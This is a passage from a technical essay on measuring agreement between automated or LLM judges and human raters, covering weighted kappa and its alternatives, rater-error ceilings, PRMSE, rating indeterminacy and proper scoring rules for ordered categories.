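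QWK also depends on how widely the essays vary in quality. Suppose one rater gives two essays a 1 and a 2, the other gives them a 2 and a 1, and both give a third essay the same score. QWK is 0.50 if that score is 3 but 0.79 if it is 4, although the raters' disagreements are identical. A system tested on essays of widely varying quality will therefore tend to have a higher QWK than the same system tested on a uniform class.

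In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) examined how dataset size, class imbalance and score range affect QWK, using a public essay dataset and synthetic ones. They found that QWK was unstable or misleading in some scenarios, and recommended variants of Gwet's AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered categories.

A small dataset alone can make QWK estimates unreliable. If scores are normally distributed and the true QWK is 0.70, the standard error is roughly 0.07 with 50 essays and 0.02 with 500. With 50 essays, estimates anywhere between 0.56 and 0.84 are unsurprising, so a system whose true QWK is exactly at the threshold passes or fails largely by luck. Skewed data make this worse, because few essays may fall outside the dominant grade.

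### Other definitions of chance

The main alternatives to weighted kappa have the same form, $(p_a - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, but define chance agreement $p_e$ differently. In observed agreement $p_a$, a match gets full credit and a near miss gets partial credit. With quadratic weights and $k$ categories, the credit when one side chooses category $i$ and the other chooses $j$ is $a_{ij} = 1 - (i-j)^2/(k-1)^2$. The shares of items that the two sides put in category $i$ are $p_i$ and $q_i$, and $\pi_i$ is their average.

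| Coefficient | What it takes as chance | $p_e$ |
|---|---|---|
| QWK | Each side draws from its own marginals | $\sum a_{ij}\,p_i q_j$ |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Both sides draw from the pooled marginals | $\sum a_{ij}\,\pi_i \pi_j$ |
| Brennan-Prediger | Every category is equally likely | $\sum a_{ij}/k^2$ |
| Gwet's AC2 | Only some ratings are guesses, and guesses are uniform | $\dfrac{\sum a_{ij}}{k(k-1)}\sum \pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ |

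Krippendorff's alpha also includes a small-sample correction and allows missing ratings and any number of raters. (The version here uses squared distances. Krippendorff's ordinal version bases the distance between two categories on how many ratings fall between them.) In large samples alpha cannot exceed QWK, and it falls further below QWK as the two sides' average grades move apart.

AC2 adds partial credit to AC1, an earlier coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet. In AC1, Gwet estimates chance agreement by multiplying the probability that a rating is a guess by the probability that two raters match when it is. The probability of a match is $1/k$ when all $k$ categories are equally likely. The probability of a guess can't be observed, so Gwet infers it from how evenly the raters use the categories. It is 1 when they use all categories equally often and 0 when they put everything in one.

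The last of Warrens's three tables, with 71 matches in the middle category, shows how much the definition of chance matters. The ratings differ by one category on 14 items, which each lose a quarter of their credit, and by two categories on 2 items, which lose all of it. Observed agreement is therefore 1 − (3.5 + 2)/100 = 0.945 under every definition of chance. The last column shows the results of the same formulas for the first table, which has no matches in the middle category.

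| | Chance agreement, *m* = 71 | Coefficient, *m* = 71 | Coefficient, *m* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWK | 0.890 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.890 | 0.502 | 0.506 |
| Brennan-Prediger | 0.667 | 0.835 | 0.431 |
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.367 | 0.913 | 0.456 |

Alpha doesn't fix either the middle-category problem or the prevalence paradox, because pooling the marginals hardly changes them here. Brennan-Prediger and AC2 both rise steeply as the number of matches grows.

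A weakness of Brennan-Prediger and AC2 is that both depend on how many categories the scale offers, including ones that nobody uses. If the same 100 items came from a five-point scale on which neither rater gave the lowest or highest grade, QWK and alpha would not change, but Brennan-Prediger would rise from 0.835 to 0.945 and AC2 from 0.913 to 0.979. This matters in practice because *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark for explanations in chemistry, reports AC2 over all five grades of a scale on which the ratings cluster near the top.

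### Whether prevalence should matter

*ChemExplain* uses AC2 because of the prevalence paradox, and other recent evaluations have made similar choices. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of LLM judges, has deliberately skewed validation sets, so it omits Cohen's kappa and relies on exact agreement, AC1 and the two-category form of Brennan-Prediger.

Kappa estimates chance agreement by multiplying the raters' marginals, which treats every rating as a possible guess. In AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet argues that this overstates chance agreement because raters guess only on hard cases and classify easy ones from knowledge. In one of his examples, two clinicians sorted 100 patients with spinal pain into three types and agreed on 65. Chance agreement is 0.48 under kappa and 0.26 under his AC1 coefficient, so kappa is 0.32 and AC1 is 0.53.

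Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, tested the coefficients on a task with known answers, which let them estimate how many matches between raters were lucky guesses. More than 300 people judged online which of several bars was the longest, and the researchers assembled the ratings into 384 sessions that varied in difficulty, number of categories and skew. As the split between answers went from 50/50 to 99/1, true reliability (agreement minus lucky matches) stayed near 0.55. Average kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04, while AC1 went from 0.59 to 0.62. Uncorrected exact agreement was the best predictor of which sessions were more reliable.

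This is good evidence that kappa can greatly overestimate guessing. But the researchers built the skewed sessions by resampling existing ratings, so the raters couldn't learn that one answer was nearly always right and start to favor it. An LLM judge that gives almost everything a 4 may be favoring 4 for that reason.

AC1 rules this possibility out by assumption. Gwet reasons that if raters put every item in one category, they "must know what they are doing". Compare the always-"no" judge from the first section with one that finds 8 of the 10 "yes" items and wrongly flags 12 of the other 90:

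| | Always "no" | Finds 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.46 |

If "yes" marks a dangerous answer, AC1 favors the judge that never catches one.

Kraemer and colleagues defended kappa's dependence on prevalence. Moons and Vandervieren (2023), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories*, quote their reply to the paradox that high reliability is very difficult to achieve with any measure when the subjects are very alike. A bathroom scale accurate to a kilogram can rank a crowd of adults by weight, but the same scale can't rank ten jockeys who are all within half a kilogram of one another.

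On this view, a low kappa in skewed data is correct if the question is whether the ratings distinguish the items, but it does not show that the raters would fail on a more varied set. Gwet's coefficients come closer to measuring how often the two sides will give the same or a similar grade on items like these. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) summarizes research on both sides of the debate. Konstantinidis, Le and Gao found in simulations that AC1 often varies less from sample to sample than kappa, while Vach and Gerke stress that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity being estimated and does not repair the original one.

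Kraemer's position seems stronger for LLM judges that have to find rare failures, because a coefficient is useless for that purpose if a judge can score well on it without ever finding one. The most direct remedy for an uninformative kappa is to collect more of the rare items. The report should then state what share of the sample they make up, since kappa may rise with that share even if the judge is no better.

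### Verbal labels

Many papers describe these coefficients in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and higher values "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary but recommended them as a guideline.

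The labels depend on the choice of weights. For gradient boosting on the summed grades above, agreement is "fair" by Cohen's kappa, "moderate" by linear kappa and "substantial" by QWK. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, applies the labels to QWK but also warns that QWK is sensitive to score distributions and to how the scale is defined.

Changing the definition of chance makes the labels even less reliable. Warrens's table with 84% exact agreement is "moderate" by QWK and "almost perfect" by AC2. Geijer and colleagues say that values of AC1 and kappa are not comparable and that the labels are inappropriate for AC1. Some authors still apply the labels to AC1. Ariel and Laban call their judges' overall AC1 of 0.718 "substantial", although Cohen's kappa for the same verdicts was 0.549, which is "moderate".

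The gap can be much wider. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating events in video, reports AC1 values between 0.782 and 0.947 for its quality checks and describes them as "substantial to near-perfect". The lowest value comes from surgical videos, where two annotators agreed on 83% of decisions. If the annotators were judging only whether each item was acceptable, those two figures imply a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, which is "fair". The always-"no" judge's AC1 of 0.89 would count as "almost perfect".

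## Human ratings as an imperfect reference

When human graders are inconsistent, even an excellent model will often disagree with them and get a low agreement score. The same model can therefore look good on one dataset and mediocre on another simply because different people graded the essays.

Reported agreement varies widely. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* covers 65 studies, most of which used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, with QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97. In one study, the values ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and dataset. Some of the variation arises because some studies reported only their best result, while others reported an average or a range. Low agreement may also be due to poor human ratings, according to the synthesis.

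A simulation can isolate the effect of the labels on a scoring system's measured performance. In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) gave 10,000 simulated responses known true scores and created a scoring system whose scores had a correlation of about 0.91 with them. They then compared the same system scores with the average grades of different pairs of simulated raters. The correlation was 0.69 when the two raters' grades had a correlation of 0.4 with each other, and 0.86 when the raters' correlation was 0.8.

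### True scores and reliability

Classical test theory, a long-established framework in educational measurement, treats the grade that rater $j$ gives essay $i$ as a true score plus an error:

$$X_{ij} = T_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The true score $T_i$ is the average grade that the essay would get from the whole population of raters. The errors average zero and are unrelated to the true score and to one another. Reliability is the share of the variance in the grades that comes from true scores. For a single rating it is:

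$$\rho_1 = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

Averaging two ratings halves the error variance, so the average is more reliable:

$$\rho_Y = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/2} = \frac{2\rho_1}{1+\rho_1}$$

Nobody can observe a true score, but two ratings per essay are enough to estimate reliability. Because the raters' errors are independent, anything their grades share must come from the true scores. If the raters are equally noisy, the correlation between their grades is $\rho_1$, the reliability of a single rater's grades. If that correlation is 0.70, the average of the two grades has a reliability of 0.82.

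### Two ceilings for QWK

These formulas give an upper limit on agreement, as Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, shows. Suppose that a model predicts every true score perfectly, and that the reference label $Y$ is the average of two ratings. The errors in $Y$ are unrelated to $T$, so the covariance of $T$ and $Y$ is just $\sigma_T^2$, and their correlation is:

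$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_Y} = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_Y} = \sqrt{\rho_Y}$$

Since QWK cannot exceed the correlation, Uto calls $\sqrt{\rho_Y}$ the theoretical ceiling. An imperfect model's correlation with the labels is its correlation with the true scores multiplied by this ceiling. This explains the two results in the simulation above, 0.91 × 0.76 = 0.69 and 0.91 × 0.94 = 0.86.

Uto's other limit, the human-like ceiling, applies to a model whose errors are as large as a single rater's. That model's scores have a reliability of $\rho_1$, so their correlation with the averaged label is $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_Y}$. The QWK between two humans is lower, at most about $\rho_1$, because both sets of scores contain the full error of a single rating. With $\rho_1$ = 0.70, human-human QWK is at most about 0.70, the human-like ceiling is 0.76 and the theoretical ceiling is 0.91.

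Uto checked the theory by simulating 1,000 essays with grades from 0 to 10, a hundred times at each noise level. The last column shows the QWK that the true scores themselves achieved against the averaged labels:

| Standard deviation of rater error | Human-human QWK | Human-like ceiling | Theoretical ceiling | QWK of the true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.991 | 0.982 |
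| 1.0 | 0.895 | 0.919 | 0.972 | 0.961 |
| 2.0 | 0.683 | 0.749 | 0.901 | 0.890 |
| 3.0 | 0.482 | 0.563 | 0.806 | 0.797 |

At noise 2.0, the formula gives a human-like ceiling of about 0.745, slightly below the printed 0.749. Human-human QWK halves between the first row and the last, while the theoretical ceiling falls by less than a fifth. The QWK for the true scores is just below the ceiling because noise makes the labels more spread out than the true scores, and this difference lowers QWK.

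### What "better than human agreement" means

Researchers have often treated human-human QWK as the limit for a model. Uto compared it with the two ceilings on two public datasets: ASAP, which has eight essay prompts, and ELLIPSE, in which raters graded English learners' essays on six traits. Uto trained a scorer based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and also took published results for a stronger system on each dataset. These are the average QWK values:

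| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Human-human | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Human-like ceiling | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| BERT scorer | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger published system | 0.817 | 0.685 |
| Theoretical ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |

On ELLIPSE, the BERT scorer's QWK was higher than the human-human QWK on five of the six traits but below the human-like ceiling on all six. Someone who looked only at the human-human figure could have concluded that the scorer was better than people, even though another human rater would probably have agreed more closely with the averaged labels used to evaluate it.

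However, the BERT scorer's correlation with the labels exceeded the human-like ceiling on four traits. It ordered the essays about as well as a single rater would have, but errors in the mean or spread of its grades lowered its QWK.

The stronger systems exceeded the human-like ceiling on all six ELLIPSE traits and on five of the eight ASAP prompts, though the comparison is approximate because their test conditions differed slightly from Uto's. If the assumptions hold, the systems' grades were closer to the raters' consensus than a typical rater's grades are. This doesn't require deeper insight into writing than a human has, because a system trained on thousands of graded essays can learn what raters do on average without reproducing the slips individual raters make when tired or careless.

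Passing the ceiling also does not show that a system is right if the raters share a bias. Suppose that differences in quality contribute a variance of 1 to every rating, a preference for long essays shared by all raters contributes 0.25, and each rater's own errors contribute 0.5. Suppose also that length is unrelated to quality. The average of two ratings then has a variance of 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. A model that measures quality perfectly has a correlation of $\sqrt{1/1.5}$ = 0.82 with the labels. A model that also reproduces the preference for length reaches $\sqrt{1.25/1.5}$ = 0.91, which equals the ceiling an evaluator would calculate from the two sets of grades. The evaluator would therefore prefer the biased model and conclude that the unbiased one could still improve. Uto acknowledges that shared bias may put the real ceiling below the estimated one.

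### Estimating accuracy against the true score

Researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US testing organization, use a measure that corrects for rater error directly. It is called the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE. With $M$ for the model's score:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(M-T)^2]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

It is 1 if the model predicts every true score perfectly and 0 if the model does no better than giving every essay the average score.

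The true scores are unknown, but the calculation needs only averages over many essays. Suppose that single human ratings have a variance of 1.00 and that the squared difference between two ratings of the same essay averages 0.60. That difference contains two raters' errors, so the error variance of one rating is 0.30, which leaves a variance of 0.70 for the true scores. If the model's mean squared error against single human ratings is 0.50, then 0.30 of it is the raters' error and 0.20 is the model's. PRMSE is 1 − 0.20/0.70 = 0.71. Without the correction for rater error, the result would be 1 − 0.50/1.00 = 0.50.

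In Loukina and colleagues' simulation, the uncorrected figure for one system ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, depending on the raters, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80. They also tested "degradation", a common alternative that subtracts human-machine agreement from human-human agreement. It ranged from −0.05 to −0.30 for the same system, so the system seemed to surpass the raters by the widest margin when the raters were worst.

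Estimating PRMSE reliably requires many essays with two ratings. When only 100 essays had two ratings and the raters were inconsistent, some estimates came out near 1.6, although the true value cannot exceed 1. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 such essays, or perhaps 500 if the raters' correlation is above 0.65.

Because PRMSE is based on squared error, a developer can't raise it by stretching the model's grades in the way that raises QWK. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) notes that PRMSE is highest when the model's grades are less spread out than the human ones, by an amount that depends on how well the model predicts the true scores.

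QWK and PRMSE can disagree sharply. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item with a QWK of 0.86 and a PRMSE of only 0.25. Those figures cannot both come from the same set of scores, since a QWK of 0.86 with equal means implies a PRMSE of at least 0.43. One possible explanation is that the QWK was computed on rounded scores and the PRMSE on unrounded ones. Suppose half the answers deserve 0 and half deserve 1, and a system scores them 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. Its rounded scores are perfect, but the PRMSE of its unrounded scores is 0.36.

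Casabianca and colleagues looked for a minimum acceptable PRMSE using one item from an English test for schoolchildren. They made its automated scores worse in several ways and checked how many pupils still got the same overall performance level as with human scores. On a shortened version of the test, the original automated scores gave 98.8% of pupils the same level. Exaggerating the spread of the scores until PRMSE fell to 0.68 left this figure at 98.7%, but shifting their mean until PRMSE fell to 0.66 lowered it to 92.2%. They tentatively suggest a minimum PRMSE of 0.70, with other supporting evidence needed for values up to about 0.95. The results come from a single item, but they show that nearly equal PRMSE values can have quite different consequences for pupils.

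### When there is no single true score

Raters sometimes disagree because more than one grade is reasonable, although the discussion so far has assumed that they disagree because they make errors. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes. An instruction can be ambiguous, giving too little context to infer what the speaker wants, or vague, relying on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype".

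Averaging human ratings can produce a label that matches no rater's view. Suppose ten raters all give one essay a 3 but split on a second essay. Five give it a 1 because they think it ignores the question, and five give it a 5 because they think it reinterprets the question brilliantly. Both essays average 3, so a model that grades both 3 agrees perfectly with the labels, even though no rater gave the second essay a 3.

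Asking the same people to grade the essays again would help to tell error from real disagreement. The error model fits well if their grades change, but badly if each rater repeats the original grade. In that case, subtracting the disagreement as noise, as PRMSE does, removes information the evaluator may want.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when raters must choose one answer even if they consider several reasonable. Suppose 30 of 100 raters call a chatbot's reply toxic and 70 call it not toxic. If all 70 consider "toxic" unreasonable, 30% of raters find that label reasonable. If half of the 70 would have accepted either label, the figure is 65%. A platform that removes replies when most raters find "toxic" a reasonable label should keep this reply in the first case and remove it in the second, but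 the recorded ratings are identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the missing information from such ratings unless the instructions say how to choose when several answers seem right.

LLM judges differ in how they make that choice. A preprint of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* estimates how often a judge that picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, this ranged from 10% to 53% across judges. On the same task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one measure of agreement with the human choices, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Picking GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

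Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges picked by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than those picked by their own method. Their method compares the answers that human raters consider reasonable with the answers that the LLM judge considers reasonable. The human sets were partly hypothetical because the datasets recorded only one choice per rater. The researchers assumed a range of values for how often people would have accepted another answer, based on what the LLM judges did. The 31% is the largest loss they found, and the usual loss may be smaller.

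The simplest remedy is better instructions. Evaluators can add a "maybe" option and require raters to use it when both "yes" and "no" seem reasonable, or tell essay raters to give the lower grade when torn between two. Otherwise, evaluators can ask raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. In the preprint's experiments, collecting these fuller answers for only 100 items, alongside the usual single choices, worked almost as well as having the full information.

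### Comparing with the whole distribution of ratings

If only single choices are available, an evaluator can still avoid reducing them to one label, and compare the judge's probabilities with the shares of raters who chose each grade. A common measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions match:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_k h_k \log\frac{h_k}{j_k}$$

Here $h_k$ is the share of humans who gave grade $k$, and $j_k$ is the judge's probability for it. Suppose 60% of raters give an essay a 3 and 40% give it a 4. A judge that puts 95% on 3 and 5% on 4 matches the majority, but its divergence is 0.56 (with natural logarithms). A judge that puts 45% on 3 and 55% on 4 gets the majority grade wrong, but its divergence is only 0.05 because its probabilities are closer to the raters' split. In the preprint's experiments, this version of the divergence was often the best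 choice when only single-choice ratings were available.

It needs more raters per essay than many datasets have. With three raters drawn from that 60/40 split, all three would give the same grade 28% of the time, and the essay would wrongly appear uncontroversial.

A statistical model can partly make up for scarce ratings by pooling information across items. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) convert an LLM judge's probabilities for each grade into one underlying score, adjust it for features such as response length, and use it to predict the probability of each human grade. With six LLM judges on two benchmarks, the adjusted predictions were more accurate than the raw ones and closer to the human ratings in KL divergence. But the method assigns each item a single underlying score, and items with the same score get the same predicted distribution,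 so it cannot distinguish an essay that everyone graded 3 from one that split the raters between 1 and 5.

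## Scoring probabilities over ordered categories

Most items have only one rating or outcome, so an evaluator usually has to compare a distribution with a single category. A scoring rule does this by assigning a number to each pair of forecast and outcome. The scores below are all penalties, so lower is better.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the categories have probabilities $q$ and reports $p$. The expected penalty is the average penalty over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities under $q$. The rule is proper if reporting $p = q$ minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other report does. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea to a 1952 paper by Good.

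A strictly proper rule is useful even if a model has no beliefs. If $q$ is how often each category occurs among similar items, the rule gives the best average score to a model that reports those frequencies. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, treats honesty and accuracy as two consequences of the same definition.

### Squared and absolute error

With two outcomes, such as rain or no rain, the forecast is a single probability $p$, and the outcome $x$ is 1 or 0. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, compare two penalties that both seem reasonable, the absolute error $|p-x|$ and the squared error $(p-x)^2$, which forecasters call the Brier score. If the forecaster believes that rain has probability $q$, the expected penalties are:

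$$E|p-x| = p + q - 2pq$$

$$E(p-x)^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first is a straight line in $p$, so its lowest point is always at 0 or 1 (unless $q$ is exactly one half, when every report does equally well). In the second, the forecaster has no control over $q(1-q)$, and the other term is zero only for an honest report. For a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70%:

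| Reported probability | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, the best report is a certainty that the forecaster doesn't have.

The same flaw affects the average probability a judge gave to the human's grade, although this looks like a natural measure for LLM judges. With two outcomes, it equals one minus the absolute error. With more than two, a judge still gets the best expected score by putting all its probability on the most likely grade. Exact agreement between the human's grade and the judge's top grade is proper but not strictly proper. It never penalizes an honest report, but it gives the same score whether the judge put 51% or 99% on its most probable grade.

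### Three scores for K categories

Number the categories 1 to $K$ and let $c$ be the correct one. Write $p_k$ for the forecast probability of category $k$, and let $o_k$ be 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. Capital letters are running totals, so $P_k$ is the probability of category $k$ or lower, and $O_k$ is 1 if the correct category is $k$ or lower. The most common strictly proper scores are then:

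$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-o_k)^2$$

$$\text{Log} = -\ln p_c$$

$$\text{RPS} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(P_k-O_k)^2$$

Epstein proposed the ranked probability score (RPS) for ordered categories in 1969. With two categories, it equals the squared error above. This form of the Brier score is twice as large because it counts both outcomes.

Only RPS uses the order of the categories. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) describes the Brier score as treating them as interchangeable labels, and the log score ignores every probability except the one given to the correct category. Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, shows the difference with two forecasts for a medical image whose correct grade is category 1:

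| Forecast | Brier | Log | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/4, 3/4, 0) | 1.125 | 1.386 | 0.281 |
| (1/4, 0, 3/4) | 1.125 | 1.386 | 0.563 |

The first forecast puts most of its probability one category away from the truth and the second puts it two away. The first has a gap of 3/4 between $P_k$ and $O_k$ at one cut point and none at the other, so its RPS is (9/16)/2 = 9/32. The second has the same gap at both cut points, which doubles the score to 9/16. (Galdran prints 1/8 and 1/4, which are the correct values for forecasts that give category 1 a probability of one half. The ratio is the same.)

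Evaluators sometimes convert such scores to a skill score, which is 0 for a baseline forecast and 1 for a perfect one. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

### Cut points and their weights

A probability distribution over low, medium and high risk gives a yes/no forecast at each of two cut points, whether the risk is above low and whether it is high. RPS is the average of the two-outcome Brier scores for these forecasts. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) writes RPS this way, as a sum over the cut points. RPS is strictly proper because a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score at each cut point only by reporting their true probability there, and these probabilities determine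 the whole distribution.

If a model puts all its probability on one category, its RPS is the number of categories it was off by, divided by $K-1$. RPS therefore extends the distances used in linear kappa to probabilities. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) notes that RPS treats the categories as equally spaced.

An evaluator can change the spacing by weighting the cut points:

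$$\text{weighted RPS} = \frac{\sum_k w_k (P_k-O_k)^2}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The weighted ranked probability score (RPS) is proper if no weight is negative, and strictly proper if all weights are positive. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) gives the same condition for the continuous version of RPS, and *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) reviews weighted versions of several other scores.

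Suppose that a clinic cares three times as much about the cut between medium and high risk as about the one between low and medium. Weights of 1 and 3 have the same effect as numbering the categories 1, 2 and 5. In a large group of similar patients, 60% turn out to be low risk, 20% medium and 20% high. Two models give every patient in the group the same forecast. The last two columns show how far each model's average score exceeds that of a model that reports the true frequencies:

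| | Low | Medium | High | Excess, equal weights | Excess, weights 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Model B | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.020 | 0.010 |

Model A is right about the low-risk patients but greatly underestimates how many are high risk, and Model B does the reverse. The weights can determine which model scores better, so the clinic should choose them before seeing any scores.

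These weights determine which boundary matters, but not how sure someone has to be before acting. A clinic that admits patients at a 5% chance of high risk gains little from a model that can tell 50% from 60%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that a proper score for a yes/no forecast is, under mild conditions, a weighted total of the losses from decisions at every probability threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives threshold $t$ a weight of $1/(t(1-t))$, so thresholds near 0 and 1 count most. If an event happens 1% of the time and a model always forecasts 0.1%, its expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than if it had forecast 1%, but its expected log score is 25% worse.

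Weather services often have to issue a single warning level without probabilities. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) propose scores for this case in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*. The scores have a risk parameter $\alpha$, and forecasters do best if they issue the highest level that has at least a $1-\alpha$ chance of being reached. With $\alpha = 0.95$ the threshold is 5%, which suits users for whom a missed event is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

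### The squared absolute RPS

Galdran recommends RPS for grading medical images but objects to two of its features. The first is that the RPS penalty grows linearly with distance, whereas the penalty in QWK, the usual metric in that field, grows with the square of the distance. The second is what Galdran calls a "hidden preference for symmetric predictions". When the middle of three categories is correct, the forecast (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) has an RPS of 0.09, which is better than the 0.1025 for (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), even though the second forecast gives the correct category more probability. The Brier and log scores both rate the second forecast as better.

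The symmetric forecast is off by 0.30 at each cut point, while the other forecast is off by 0.45 at one and 0.05 at the second. The other forecast scores worse because the gaps are squared, so one large gap adds more to the penalty than two moderate ones.

This is probably not a defect, because a single outcome can't show which forecast was better. If the true frequencies are 30%, 40% and 30%, the symmetric forecast should score better in the long run, and under RPS it does, by an average of 0.0425 per item. If they are 45%, 50% and 5%, the other forecast scores better by the same amount.

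Galdran's remedy, the squared absolute RPS, averages the absolute gaps and then squares the result:

$$\text{sa-RPS} = \left(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}|P_k-O_k|\right)^2$$

(This version, from Galdran's worked example, ranges from 0 to 1 as intended. The paper's general formula squares the sum before dividing by $K-1$, so it can exceed 1.) The symmetric forecast still scores 0.09, but the other now scores 0.0625, which is better.

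Unfortunately, the new score is not proper. Take a forecaster who has no idea which of three categories is correct and believes that each has a probability of one third. Here is what this forecaster gets for reporting that belief and for claiming to be certain of the middle category:

| Correct category | Honest report (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | False certainty (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
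| 2 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Expected sa-RPS | 0.204 | 0.167 |

The false claim never scores worse than an honest forecast and sometimes scores better, so this forecaster would make it even without knowing the odds. Under ordinary RPS, where lower is better, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.222 and the falsely certain one 0.333.

sa-RPS has the same flaw as absolute error because it uses the absolute value of the error at each cut point. Squaring the total afterwards fixes this only when there is a single cut point, because the score then equals the two-outcome Brier score. With three or more categories, a developer who trains or selects models by sa-RPS may reward unjustified confidence.

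Galdran supports the remedy with an experiment on images of heart-valve disease, which has three grades, and diabetic eye disease, which has five. A neural network gave each test image a probability for every grade. For each score, Galdran ranked the forecasts, discarded the worst ones step by step, and calculated QWK using the most probable grade for each remaining image. QWK rose fastest when the forecasts were ranked by sa-RPS and almost as fast with RPS. It rose clearly more slowly with the Brier and log scores.

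This is good evidence that distance-sensitive scores detect the errors that lower QWK. But it is not surprising that sa-RPS did best, because when a forecast is certain of one category, sa-RPS equals the squared distance from the truth, which is exactly QWK's penalty. The experiment also used forecasts from a network trained on the log score, so it couldn't show what happens when a developer optimizes for sa-RPS.

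Adding to RPS the squared distance between the forecast's mean grade and the correct grade penalizes distant misses more heavily and keeps the score strictly proper. The squared distance alone is proper, but not strictly, because it doesn't depend on how spread out the forecast is.

### Locality or distance

A score is local if it depends only on the probability given to the correct category. With three or more categories, the log score is essentially the only local proper score, a result that Gneiting and Raftery attribute to Bernardo. Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable and point to atmospheric scientists who preferred scores sensitive to distance.

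Much of the recent argument has been about football. Constantinou and Fenton recommended RPS in 2012 because a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, disagrees, and discusses one of their hypothetical matches, which the home team wins:

| Forecast | Home win | Draw | Away win | Log | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
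| α | 57% | 33% | 10% | 0.562 | 0.097 |
| β | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.511 | 0.100 |

RPS ranks α first although β gave the actual result more probability. Wheatcroft points out that RPS would do so even if a home win were certain, and would therefore reward probability placed on a draw that could not happen. Constantinou and Fenton had already argued that α is more useful for a bet against an away win, since it gives the other two results 90% and β gives them only 80%. Wheatcroft answers that anyone placing that bet should separately score the yes/no forecast of whether the away team wins.

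That answer is less convincing for grades and risk ratings. People bet on the three possible results of a football match as separate labels, but an ordered grade often matters because of the thresholds it crosses, and different users may act at different thresholds. RPS scores the yes/no forecast at every threshold and averages the scores.

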